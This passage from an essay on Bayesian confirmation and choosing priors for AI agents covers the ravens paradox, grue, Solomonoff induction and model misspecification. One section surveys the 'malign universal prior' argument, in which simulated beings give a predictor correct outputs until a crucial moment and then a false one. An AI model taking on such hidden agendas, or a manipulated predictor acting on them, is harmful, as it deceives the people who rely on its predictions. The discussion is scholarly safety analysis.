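The last two conflict with the Bayesian account, on which evidence confirms a hypothesis by raising its probability. Suppose we learn that a die roll came up three or lower. The probability of a two rises from 1/6 to 1/3, but the probability of an even number, which follows from a two, falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The evidence also confirms a one just as much as a two, though they are incompatible. Fitelson and Hawthorne's *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens* credits Rudolf Carnap with first showing that special consequence fails on this account. Carnap later acknowledged that he had used "confirmation" both for an increase in probability and for a probability above some threshold.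 Special consequence holds in the second sense, but Nicod's criterion doesn't, because a single instance can't in general make a law probable, as *The Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2005) points out.

The equivalence condition is much harder to give up, and it leads to Hempel's paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A white shoe is a non-black non-raven, so by Nicod's criterion it supports the second statement, and by the equivalence condition it also supports the first. It seems, then, that we could gather evidence about ravens without observing any.

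Hempel accepted this conclusion. He thought it looks wrong only because we tacitly use other knowledge. If we already know that something is a shoe, for example, we learn nothing about ravens from its color. This explanation is sensible, but Fitelson and Hawthorne observe that it is inconsistent with Hempel's own theory, because on that theory evidence that confirms a hypothesis for someone with no other information still confirms it for someone who has more.

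The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes a more practical defect. Under Hempel's original theory, evidence neither confirms nor disconfirms a hypothesis when the two share no vocabulary, as with spots in a telescope image and Newton's law of gravitation. The leak agent would have the same problem, since its evidence is an electrical signal and its hypothesis is about a pipe.

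### Counting ravens and shoes

The usual Bayesian response is that both objects support the law, but by very different amounts. Suppose there are a million objects, and the agent gives a credence of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses about them:

| | All ravens are black | Half of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Black ravens | 100 | 50 |
| Non-black ravens | 0 | 50 |
| Black non-ravens | 99,900 | 99,950 |
| Non-black non-ravens | 900,000 | 899,950 |

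The agent draws an object at random, checks its kind and color, and puts it back. A black raven is twice as likely if the law is true, so drawing one raises the credence in the law from 0.5 to 0.667. A white shoe belongs in the bottom row, where the ratio is 900,000 to 899,950, or about 1.00006, so drawing one raises the credence from 0.5 to about 0.500014. About 12,500 white shoes would raise the credence as much as one black raven.

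These figures depend on the agent drawing at random from all the objects. If it drew only from the ravens, a black one would still double the odds. But if a museum guide had decided in advance to show the agent a black raven, the agent would see one under either hypothesis, and seeing it would support neither. So if a designer gives an agent a list of observations, the agent also needs to know how they were selected.

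In *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, Karmon (2026) argues that the standard response fails even with random sampling, because there are so many more shoes than ravens. In the example, if the law is true, the agent will draw on average 9,000 non-black non-ravens for every black raven. Together, those 9,000 multiply the odds by about 1.65, which is not negligible compared with the raven's factor of 2. Karmon imagines that his late grandmother never saw a raven or heard what color they are. Since she lived more than twice as long as he has, she might have had better evidence than he does that ravens are black, just from seeing more household objects. He concludes that a non-black non-raven must not support the law at all.

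The table suggests how to get that result. The total number of non-black things is 900,000 in both columns, so if 50 ravens are not black, 50 other things must be black to compensate, and it is hard to see why they would be. Fitelson and Hawthorne report that Peter Vranas found no good argument for this assumption in the literature, and they derive the comparison between ravens and shoes from weaker assumptions. If the numbers of black and non-black non-ravens are instead the same in both columns, the white shoe gives no support, while the black raven still doubles the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a general version of this result, which seems a better treatment of the paradox than the usual one.

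### When a black raven counts against the law

Background knowledge can turn an instance of a law into evidence against it. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, describes an agent that knows it lives in one of two worlds. One has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. The agent picks a bird at random and gets a black crow. Picking a black crow is about ten times as likely in the second world, where the law "all crows are black" is false. If the agent's credence in the law was 0.5, it should fall to about 0.09.

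Hempel replied that he had meant the criterion for an agent with no background knowledge. Good then imagined an infinitely intelligent newborn who thinks it very unlikely that there are any crows. If there are none, "all crows are black" is trivially true, so the newborn starts out thinking the law very probable. Finding a black crow shows that crows exist and makes the law less probable. Fitelson and Hawthorne find this unconvincing, but they credit Patrick Maher with a rigorous counterexample that uses no background knowledge.

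In *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that, for an idealized learner that starts from the universal prior, which spreads credence over all computable hypotheses, seeing a black raven would at some points lower its credence that all ravens are black. If the prior is normalized and the observations follow a computable, deterministic sequence, this happens only finitely many times. They blame Nicod's criterion, the rule that instances support laws, rather than the learner. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) argues that we can refute any rule of induction if we may choose the background knowledge freely. Since a working agent always has some background knowledge, it can treat Nicod's criterion only as a rule of thumb.

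### Grue

Even when instances support a law, they also support rival laws. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue" for anything that is first observed before some future time *t* and is green, or is not observed before *t* and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first observed after *t*.

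Suppose a program computes support from the form of sentences alone. Given a long list of observations such as "emerald 1 is green", it returns a probability of 0.9 for "the first emerald observed after *t* is green". If we replace "green" with "grue" throughout, the observations are still true and their form hasn't changed, so the program must return 0.9 for "the first emerald observed after *t* is grue", which means that the emerald is blue. The program has given a probability of 0.9 to each of two statements that can't both be true, so its probabilities are incoherent.

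Whether a predicate mentions a time depends on which predicates a language starts with, so banning predicates that mention a time would not always favor "green" over "grue". Goodman showed this by introducing "bleen", which swaps the two colors in "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if first observed before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so for that person "green" is the predicate that mentions a time. A program can prefer "green", but it needs some basis other than the form of the sentences.

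Bayes' theorem doesn't supply that preference. Each green emerald observed before *t* has probability 1 under both hypotheses. If the agent starts with a credence of 0.09 that all emeralds are green and 0.01 that all are grue, the ratio will still be 9 to 1 after a million such emeralds. The hypothesis that the leak alarm's rates will swap at midnight has the same structure as the grue hypothesis.

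Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because it is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in past predictions. A designer who follows him must give the agent a record of those predictions, or a vocabulary already shaped by them. This is easy enough, but the record doesn't help with newly coined scientific terms, and the agent would prefer "grue" if people had used that word instead.

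W. V. Quine wanted to restrict support to natural kinds, groups of things that really resemble one another. The designer would then need to list the natural kinds or give the agent a way to recognize them, and nobody has a satisfactory general test. Ruling out anything that involves a cutoff wouldn't work, because water is a natural kind and changes abruptly from ice to liquid at 0 degrees Celsius.

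Another proposal is to prefer simpler hypotheses, which requires the designer to choose a language in which to measure simplicity. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, the grue hypothesis is shorter than the green one. The choice of language therefore determines which hypothesis is preferred, as the choice of predicates did before.

All three replies still require the designer to build something into the AI. But the designer's task is easier than the philosopher's, because a designer who shares the preference for "green" can build it in without knowing what justifies it, which is the question the philosopher wants to answer.

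### Measuring support

So far "more support" has had no exact meaning. Three common measures of how much evidence E supports a hypothesis H are:

- the *difference* measure, P(H | E) − P(H);
- the *ratio* measure, log [P(H | E) / P(H)];
- the *log-likelihood-ratio* measure, log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

Each is positive when E raises the probability of H and negative when E lowers it. They also agree about which of two pieces of evidence better supports a given hypothesis, if the agent starts from the same credences in both cases. Otherwise they can disagree. The leak agent's credence went from 0.02 to 0.279 after the first alarm, and from 0.279 to 0.88 after the second, which was independent and equally reliable. With logarithms to base 10, the measures give:

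| | First alarm | Second alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Ratio | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| Log-likelihood-ratio | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The second alarm is stronger evidence than the first on the difference measure, weaker on the ratio measure, and equally strong on the log-likelihood-ratio measure. The log-likelihood-ratio measure seems best if we want to know how informative each alarm is, since the sensors have the same error rates. The difference measure is more natural if we want to know how much each alarm changed the agent's confidence.

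The ratio measure has the odd consequence that the alarm supports "there is a leak and the mayor is left-handed" as much as it supports "there is a leak", because the alarm is equally likely given either hypothesis. On the other two measures, adding the irrelevant claim reduces the support.

An agent that conditionalizes can use its posterior to choose an act without any of these measures. It needs one to report how strong its evidence was or to decide which sensor is worth repairing.

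### Evidence the agent already has

All three measures give zero support when the agent is already certain of the evidence, because P(H | E) = P(H) when P(E) = 1. Clark Glymour made this problem famous in 1980. For decades before Einstein published general relativity, astronomers had known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory accounted for the extra shift, and physicists took this as important support. But a Bayesian who was already certain of the shift couldn't say that it raised the probability of the theory.

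Artificial agents can have this problem too. Suppose the leak agent conditionalizes on the alarm, and a week later its software generates a new hypothesis, that a particular joint has cracked. The alarm should support this hypothesis, but the agent's credence that the alarm went off is already 1.

One reply, which Daniel Garber developed in 1983, is that the agent does learn something new, namely that the hypothesis entails the evidence. This requires credences below 1 in logical truths, which a logical inductor can have. John Earman objects that the reply addresses a different question, because Mercury's orbit itself supported Einstein's theory, not someone's discovery about what the theory entails.

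Colin Howson replies by asking what the agent's credences would have been if it hadn't known the evidence. For a person this can be very hard to say. Einstein, for example, might never have thought of the theory without it. The question is easier for a machine whose designer has stored its original prior and its observations. If that prior doesn't include the new hypothesis, the agent needs some way to give the hypothesis a starting credence before working through the stored evidence again. Other Bayesians hold that hypotheses have objective likelihoods, which don't depend on whether anyone has already made the observation. This works well when the hypothesis specifies the chances, as in the alarm example.

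If old evidence can count, the agent must avoid giving it too much weight. A hypothesis that a program builds to fit its stored readings will fit them even if it is false. Some philosophers therefore exclude any evidence used to construct the hypothesis. Statisticians do something similar in cross-validation, where they fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest.

### Comparing hypotheses without priors

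The statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober defend *likelihoodism*, which avoids several of these difficulties by using evidence only to compare hypotheses. Evidence favors whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strongly. An alarm favors a leak over no leak by 19 to 1, whatever the agent's prior.

This is attractive partly because "not H" often has no definite likelihood. In the raven example, a black raven doubled the odds only because the alternative was that half the ravens are black. If the alternative had been that 99 of the 100 are black, the factor would have been about 1.01. The agent can make each comparison without a prior, but to combine the alternatives into "not every raven is black", it must assign each one a probability.

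But likelihoods alone don't determine what an agent should believe. In Sober's own example, someone hears a noise in the attic. The hypothesis that gremlins are bowling there makes the noise very probable, and the noise may well favor it over more ordinary explanations, but hardly anyone should believe it. Likelihoods also don't determine what an agent should do, since leak agents with the same alarm but different priors can be right to act differently. Likelihoodism is therefore a reasonable account of how to report evidence, but an agent that has to act also needs priors.

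### Popper's alternative

Karl Popper rejected confirmation altogether. He held that no amount of favorable evidence makes a universal law probable, because in an infinite universe its probability is always zero. He thought scientists should instead propose bold hypotheses and try to refute them. He called a hypothesis that survives severe tests *corroborated*, by which he meant that it has performed well so far, not that it is more likely to be true.

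An agent built on these lines would focus on tests that could prove it wrong, which is a good habit. But deciding that a test has refuted a hypothesis is rarely simple. If water covers the floor and the alarm is silent, either the alarm is unreliable or someone has cut the wire. Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that, in general, a failed prediction counts against a hypothesis only in combination with the other assumptions used to derive the prediction.

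The greater difficulty is that the agent needs some expectation about what the pipe will do next to decide about the valve. If corroboration gives the agent no reason to expect anything, the agent can't choose. If corroboration does give it a reason, then corroboration looks very much like confirmation under another name. Corroboration also faces Goodman's problem, because the green and grue hypotheses have survived the same tests.

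### Negarestani on purely inductive intelligence

The philosopher Reza Negarestani, in an essay published by Glass Bead, uses several of these problems to argue against a view of artificial general intelligence. On this view, intelligence consists entirely of induction, and a learner predicts well by finding short descriptions of its past data. His main example is Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Negarestani makes four main objections.

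Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, with people who "remember" an unreal past. An agent's records exist in the present, and they could be the same whatever happened earlier. An inductive agent relies on these records before it makes any prediction.

Negarestani then uses grue to argue that no formal rule can pick out the right predicates. He adds an argument from Hilary Putnam that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Suppose a program predicts each day whether an alarm will ring. We can run the program and have the alarm do the opposite of whatever it predicts. A computer can generate the resulting sequence, so its pattern is computable, but the program gets every day wrong.

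Negarestani's last objection is that the appeal to simplicity is circular. Solomonoff's proof that his method leads to the truth assumes that a computable process generates the data. Negarestani argues that the method in effect makes the same assumption by favoring compressible data, so the proof shows only that predictors that assume computability are reliable if computability holds.

These are good objections to the claim that a learner could succeed in every possible world, or could justify its method without assumptions. They don't support Negarestani's alternative nearly as well. He thinks that general intelligence must combine induction with deduction, abduction (inference to an explanation) and an understanding of concepts. But Putnam's construction uses only the program's predictions, so it works against any computer program that makes predictions, including one that combines all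 of these methods. Deduction can't solve Hume's problem either, since by Negarestani's own account it adds nothing to the content of its premises. And an agent that infers explanations must still choose between the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are grue.

Negarestani also says that no one could call a purely inductive machine rational. That may be right if rationality requires a machine to justify its assumptions from nothing, but people would fail that test too. An agent can predict well without passing it. If emeralds stay green after *t*, an agent with a built-in preference for "green" will predict their color correctly, even though it can't prove the preference correct.

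## Choosing the starting probabilities

A built-in preference for "green" and the leak agent's 0.02 are both starting probabilities. An agent that conditionalizes needs a prior before its first observation, and coherence rules out very few priors. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed general methods for choosing a prior, some of which should work even when the designer knows almost nothing about the world the agent will face.

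### Indifference

The oldest method is the *principle of indifference*. If an agent has no more reason to believe one of *n* alternatives than any other, it should give each a credence of 1/*n*. This works well for dice and lotteries, where everyone agrees on what the alternatives are.

In other cases, people may not agree on how to list the alternatives. If the leak agent gives each alternative equal probability, its prior for a leak is 1/2 when the alternatives are "leak" and "no leak", but 2/3 when they are "leak in the basement", "leak upstairs" and "no leak", even though it knows equally little about the pipe in both cases.

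Bas van Fraassen's example of a cube factory shows that dividing the alternatives more finely doesn't solve the problem. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and the agent knows nothing else about them. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm?

| Quantity the agent is indifferent about | Full range | Range for a side of at most 1 cm | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
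| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, so an agent that applied the principle to each of them would be incoherent.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes suggested using a prior that gives the same answers whatever units we measure in. For a length, that prior spreads credence evenly over the logarithm of the length. If the sides range from 0.5 to 2 cm, the chance of a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2, whether we start from lengths, areas or volumes. This is progress, but the answer now depends on the smallest cube the factory makes. If the smallest side is 0.01 cm instead, the chance is about 0.87. With no lower limit, as in van Fraassen's version, the credences add up to infinity, so they can't be probabilities.

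### Maximum entropy

Designers usually know something about the agent's surroundings, and in 1957 Jaynes proposed a way to use such partial knowledge. The *entropy* of a set of probabilities is the sum of −p log p over all the alternatives, and it is highest when the probabilities are equal. Jaynes's rule is to choose the prior with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. If we know nothing, the rule reduces to the principle of indifference.

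Suppose a pipe may be intact, have a slow leak of 1 liter an hour, or have a fast leak of 2 liters an hour. The water bills show an average loss of 0.5 liters an hour. Many priors fit this average, such as 0.5 for intact and 0.5 for a slow leak. The one with the highest entropy gives 0.616 to an intact pipe, 0.268 to a slow leak and 0.116 to a fast leak.

Now suppose the designer lists slow leaks at a joint and slow leaks elsewhere as separate alternatives. The bills are the same, but the highest-entropy prior now gives 0.5625 to an intact pipe, 0.375 to slow leaks combined and 0.0625 to a fast leak. The credence in a fast leak has nearly halved because of a distinction that has nothing to do with fast leaks. With continuous quantities, the designer also has to choose a scale on which to measure evenness, and different scales again give the cube factory's three different answers.

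Maximum entropy is still a sensible way to fill in what the designer doesn't know, provided that the designer already has good reasons for the list of alternatives, since maximum entropy can't supply them.

### Carnap's rule and Hume's problem

In 1952 Carnap described a family of priors with one adjustable number, λ. Suppose an agent has seen *n* successes in *N* trials, and each trial has *k* possible outcomes. Its credence that the next trial will be a success is then

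(n + λ/k) / (N + λ)

The agent behaves as if it had already seen λ imaginary trials, divided evenly among the possible outcomes. The larger λ is, the more slowly it learns. Suppose engineers repeatedly make the pipe leak to see whether the alarm rings, and it rings every time. With two possible outcomes, the agent's credence that it will ring in the next test is:

| λ | After 10 tests | After 100 tests | After 1,000 tests |
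|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.545 | 0.750 | 0.955 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the other extreme, an agent with a λ of 0 needs only one test to become certain that the alarm will ring in the next one.

The agent with an infinite λ never learns from experience. It treats every sequence of results as equally likely, so it gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten results a credence of 1/1,024, and its credence that the tenth result will be a success stays at 1/2 whatever the first nine were. A designer could create this agent by applying the principle of indifference to whole sequences. If the designer instead applied the principle to the *number* of successes, and treated all orders of a given number as equally likely, the agent would have λ = 2.

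Hume rejected the appeal to past experience as circular. He also argued that logic alone can't prove that the future will resemble the past, because we can imagine without contradiction that the course of nature changes tomorrow. The agent with an infinite λ illustrates this second point. It is coherent and conditionalizes on everything it sees, but its predictions ignore the past, so coherence doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction.

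Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes what he calls the Bayesian establishment view. On this view, the prior expresses an agent's inductive assumptions, and the agent's predictions can be justified only relative to those assumptions. The assumptions suit some circumstances and not others, and nothing justifies them absolutely.

Hans Reichenbach granted that we can't show that induction will succeed, but thought we could show that it succeeds if any method does. If the share of successes settles at some value in the long run, an agent that predicts from observed frequencies will find that value. But an agent with any finite λ will find it too, so the argument gives no reason to prefer 0.917 to 0.545 after ten tests, when a designer may have to decide whether to trust the alarm.

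Carnap's rule also ignores the order of observations. If an alarm rings in every other test, the agent's credence that it will ring in the next one stays near 0.5, and the agent never learns the pattern. Putnam objected that a good inductive method should eventually detect any pattern that a computer could generate. The rule gives zero credence to any universal law, such as that the alarm always rings, whatever the agent has observed. With λ = 2, after ten rings in ten tests, the credence that the alarm will ring in all of the next 1,000 tests is 11/1,011, or about 0.011, and it falls toward 0 as the number of future tests grows.

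### The universal prior

Solomonoff proposed a prior in 1964 that does detect all such patterns. It treats everything the agent observes as a string of 0s and 1s, and each hypothesis as a computer program that prints such a string. We first choose a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The prior weight of a string *x* is then

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over the programs p whose output begins with x

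where the length is in bits, and we leave out any program that merely adds unread bits to a shorter one. The weight 2^(−length) is the chance of writing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. To predict whether the next bit will be a 1, the agent divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x).

For example, suppose the agent has seen a thousand 0s, and only two programs fit. One prints 0s forever and is 20 bits long. The other prints a thousand 0s and then switches to 1s, and is 35 bits long. The shorter program gets 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer one, so the agent is nearly certain that the next bit will be a 0. Infinitely many programs actually fit, and the agent has to add up their weights. The resulting probabilities for the next bit add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs stop printing, but we can rescale them.

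The main result in favor of this prior is a convergence theorem. If the data come from a process whose probabilities a computer could calculate, then with probability 1 the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities. The theorem holds because the true process is among the hypotheses and has some positive weight *w*, so the mixture of all hypotheses always assigns the data at least *w* times the probability that the true process assigns them.

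Sterkenburg shows that the same inequality gives a guarantee for every sequence, whatever produced it. This is a better version of the guarantee Reichenbach wanted. Suppose we penalize a predictor on each bit by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Over the whole sequence, the mixture's total penalty exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most −log₂ *w*, where *w* is that predictor's weight. If the weight is 2^(−100), the mixture falls behind that predictor by at most 100 bits, even over a billion observations.

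Unfortunately, no computer can calculate the universal prior. A program that did so would learn every computable pattern, which Putnam's construction rules out.

The prior also depends on the choice of machine, just as simplicity depended on the choice of language in the case of grue. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes a "gruesome" machine on which a program that prints some 0s and then 1s is shorter than one that prints only 0s. An agent using this machine could expect a 1 after a long run of 0s.

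### Is the universal prior malign?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that intelligent beings in simulated universes could manipulate the universal prior's predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a fuller version of the argument. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of those universes. The beings might work out that programs like the one simulating them have weight in the universal prior, and that people elsewhere use this prior to make important decisions. If they wanted to influence those decisions, they could make their universe output correct predictions until a crucial moment and then a false one.

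Suppose the leak agent used the universal prior. One program that fits its readings simulates our physics and reads off the signal at the alarm. A second program simulates a universe whose inhabitants predict the same signal but want the building to flood. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight, so the agent can ignore the second program if the first is 10 bits shorter, but will trust the second if it is the shorter one by 10 bits.

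The ordinary program is not obviously shorter, because it has to specify where in the universe the readings come from, and this could take many bits. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains that the universal prior has no built-in assumption that its data come from a sensor attached to a computer rather than from inside a star. Beings who only want to influence decision-makers would look for places with such sensors, so their program can leave out part of the location's description. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to specify a universe with intelligent life, and that the observations behind an important decision take at least a million bytes.

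There are several replies:

- *The hidden agenda costs bits.* Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that adding even 10 bits of instructions for an agent with goals divides a theory's prior by 1,024, and that an agenda would also make its predictions worse. Xu had already answered the point about length: nobody writes the agenda into the program, because the beings come up with it themselves. The reply is stronger for the system that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, whose hypotheses are sparse networks of causes and effects and not arbitrary programs.
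- *The beings don't know how to send a message.* In the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critic objects that the beings can't find out which features of their universe the program prints. Christiano answers that they can try many at once. He thinks that they would still do better than an ordinary camera, which nobody built with the program's output in mind.
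- *The beings can't simulate their targets.* The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, notes that beings in a computable universe can't simulate anyone using an incomputable prior. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but a practical substitute would favor fast programs, and a program that runs a whole universe is slow. A commenter replies that influence may not require a full simulation. An expert can guess how a government decides which of ten advisers to trust without hiring ten copies of them.

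Wyeth takes the argument seriously but doubts that it works in practice. The beings would have to evolve early, have a lot of computing power, and care about universes they will never visit. Their hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument doesn't depend on the universal prior, since any predictor that thinks it is probably in a simulation could be manipulated in the same way.

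The dispute depends on the relative lengths of programs that nobody has written, so Xu's byte counts can't settle it. The argument does show that preferring short programs is different from preferring hypotheses that we find simple. A designer could exclude slow programs, which would remove most simulated universes. But this would also remove any program that simulates our own universe in full, so the agent would have to rely on approximate hypotheses.

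### Zero probabilities and convergence

Besides coherence, many Bayesians require *regularity*, which means that no contingent hypothesis (one that could be true and could be false) should have a credence of 0. An agent that gave such a hypothesis a credence of 0 would accept a bet that loses everything if the hypothesis is true and wins nothing if it is false. It could also never come to believe the hypothesis by conditionalizing.

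No agent can be fully regular if there are too many incompatible hypotheses. At most 10 of them can have a credence of at least 0.1 each, at most 100 can have at least 0.01 each, and so on. All the hypotheses with positive credence therefore fit in a numbered list, but no numbered list can include every exact value of a continuous quantity such as pressure.

Some philosophers suggest using infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson objects with an example of an infinite series of coin tosses. Let *p* be the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss. This is half the probability that it lands heads on every toss after the first. The tosses after the first are also an infinite series of fair tosses, so that probability should also be *p*. Then *p* is half of *p*, so it must be 0, not an infinitesimal. Defenders of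 infinitesimals deny that the two series must have the same probability.

The universal prior is regular for computable hypotheses. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) lists among its principles that every hypothesis consistent with the observations keeps a positive weight. But an agent that runs on a computer can't have a prior that is regular even for computable hypotheses. Its prior can be used to compute a sequence in which each bit is the one the agent considers less likely, given the bits before it. The agent's credence in the bits so far at least halves with each new bit, so its credence in the whole sequence is 0.

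A designer can at least give a positive credence to every *finite* sequence, so that the agent can always conditionalize. This isn't enough for learning, because the agent with an infinite λ also gives every finite sequence a positive credence, yet it never learns from what it observes.

Regularity matters partly because of the hope that the choice of prior will stop mattering as evidence accumulates. After one alarm, the three leak agents from earlier, with priors of 0.0001, 0.02 and 0.5, disagree about whether to close the valve. After five independent alarms, all three have a credence of at least 0.996 in a leak, while a fourth agent with a prior of 0 still has a credence of 0.

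David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose two agents conditionalize on the same growing body of evidence, and each gives positive credence to every proposition that the other gives positive credence. Then each is certain at the start that their credences about all future observations will get arbitrarily close to each other.

The Carnapian agents with λ = 2 and λ = 100 satisfy the condition. But the theorem doesn't apply to the agents with λ = 2 and an infinite λ, because the agent with an infinite λ is certain that the alarm will ring in exactly half of all tests in the long run, while the agent with λ = 2 gives that exact share a credence of 0.

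The theorem also gives no bound on how long convergence will take, and it guarantees convergence only according to the agents' own probabilities. Two agents could agree about everything so far and still disagree about whether the alarm's rates will swap next week.

Defenders of the universal prior use this theorem to answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of machine. Switching machines changes each weight by at most a constant factor, so every version of the prior assigns a credence of 0 to the same propositions, and the differences between versions should disappear as evidence accumulates. When others object that no computer can calculate the prior, defenders answer that a computer can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

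Neth argues that these two answers conflict. Each computable approximation assigns credence 0 to some computable sequence, and two approximations may assign 0 to different sequences. The theorem's condition then fails, and two agents using these approximations may disagree forever. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that in such cases at least one of the agents must assign positive credence to their ending up in maximal disagreement.

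One could reply that the agent's real prior is the incomputable one, and that the approximation only estimates it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have a prior that it could never represent or act on. That doubt seems right for a machine, whose prior is whatever its software makes it behave as if it had. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats language models as approximations of this kind. If they are, the theory doesn't guarantee that any two of them will come to agree.

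### When no hypothesis is true

A designer who can't include every hypothesis may leave out the true one. Statisticians call a model that omits the true hypothesis *misspecified*. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that misspecification is usually worse than a bad prior, because more data reduces the prior's influence but generally doesn't fix a misspecified model.

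Under standard conditions, the agent's credence settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra penalty, on the logarithmic measure used above, that we expect from predicting with the hypothesis instead of with the truth. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about how often the alarm rings when there is a leak, 0.95 and 0.5, and the true figure is 0.75. After 100 leaks and 75 alarms, the evidence favors 0.5 by about 12,400 to 1, although 0.75 is nearer to 0.95. The 0.95 hypothesis gives a silent alarm a probability of only 0.05, so it incurs a large logarithmic penalty for each of the 25 silent alarms. The agent becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis and can't detect the error from its posterior.

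Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a worse failure. They fitted a standard regression model, which assumes the same amount of noise at every data point, to data where the amount varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex models. The usual theorems about misspecified models don't cover this case.

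Their remedy is to raise each likelihood to a power *w*, called the learning rate, before updating. A value below 1 makes the agent learn more slowly, and their SafeBayes method picks the value from the data. They call its results "quite encouraging". Jewson reviews other methods for choosing *w*, and methods that replace the logarithmic penalty with one less sensitive to outliers.

Caution of this kind can lead to the wrong action when the model is right. With *w* = 0.5, a leak alarm multiplies the odds by √19, or about 4.4, instead of 19. The leak agent's credence rises from 0.02 to only 0.08, so it leaves the valve open when it should have closed it. An agent that uses such a rule also no longer conditionalizes on its stated likelihoods, but this doesn't necessarily expose it to Lewis's bookmaker. If the agent doesn't trust those likelihoods, they aren't its conditional credences, and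 the bookmaker can't assume that it will bet on them.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, discusses a different remedy in AXRP's *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Suppose an agent has a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered bits of a sequence but no idea about the odd ones, so it treats those as fair coin tosses. If a third of the odd bits are actually 1s, the true process is outside the agent's prior and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Kosoy's approach replaces the single prior with a set of probability functions, which can give definite predictions for the even bits and leave the odd bits open.

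### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, are often taken to show that no learning method can make the choice of prior unnecessary. Suppose a program has seen ten bits and must predict the next three. Averaged over the eight possible continuations, any method gets exactly 1.5 bits right, whether it predicts that patterns will continue, predicts that they will break, or guesses.

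The average gives every continuation the same weight, as does the prior of the agent with an infinite λ. The theorem therefore shows that no method beats any other *if* the past is no guide to the future. It gives us no reason to think that the past is no guide, so it doesn't show that all methods do equally well in our world.

In another version, which doesn't use an average, every learning method fails on some task where another method succeeds. Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, though he adds that the exact results depend on how we define the task and success at it. The guarantee for Bayesian mixtures is compatible with this, because a mixture is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best predictor it contains, and that predictor may be poor.

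The theorems give designers a reason to state an agent's assumptions openly, but they don't show that all sets of assumptions are equally good.

### Subjective and objective Bayesians

*Subjective* Bayesians, following Ramsey, de Finetti and Leonard Savage, hold that rationality requires coherence and conditionalization but otherwise allows any prior. Some also require regularity. *Objective* Bayesians such as Jaynes hold that the available information determines a single prior, or at least greatly narrows the choice.

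The objection to the subjective view is that an agent can be rational by its standards and still never learn, or start out almost certain that its inputs come from a test rig. Subjective Bayesians can reply that they too think these agents are badly wrong, but that they judge this from their own priors and there is no neutral standpoint to judge from. Objective Bayesians face a different objection, that their methods give different answers under different descriptions, as they did for the cubes, the slow leaks and the two Turing machines. They need a reason to prefer one description, and none of the methods above provides it.

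Most people on both sides accept David Lewis's Principal Principle: an agent that knows the objective chance of an event, and has no better information, should adopt that chance as its credence. To apply this to the leak agent, somebody still has to decide which group of pipes is relevant. Suppose that 2% of pipes leak, but 5% of pipes as old as this one do. After one alarm, the credence in a leak is 0.279 with a prior of 0.02 and 0.5 with a prior of 0.05.

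The subjective view gives less guidance to an AI's designer than to a person forming their own beliefs, because a person already has opinions to start from, while a machine has none until someone chooses them. The natural course is for designers to build in their own well-informed credences, and to use something like maximum entropy where they have no such credences.

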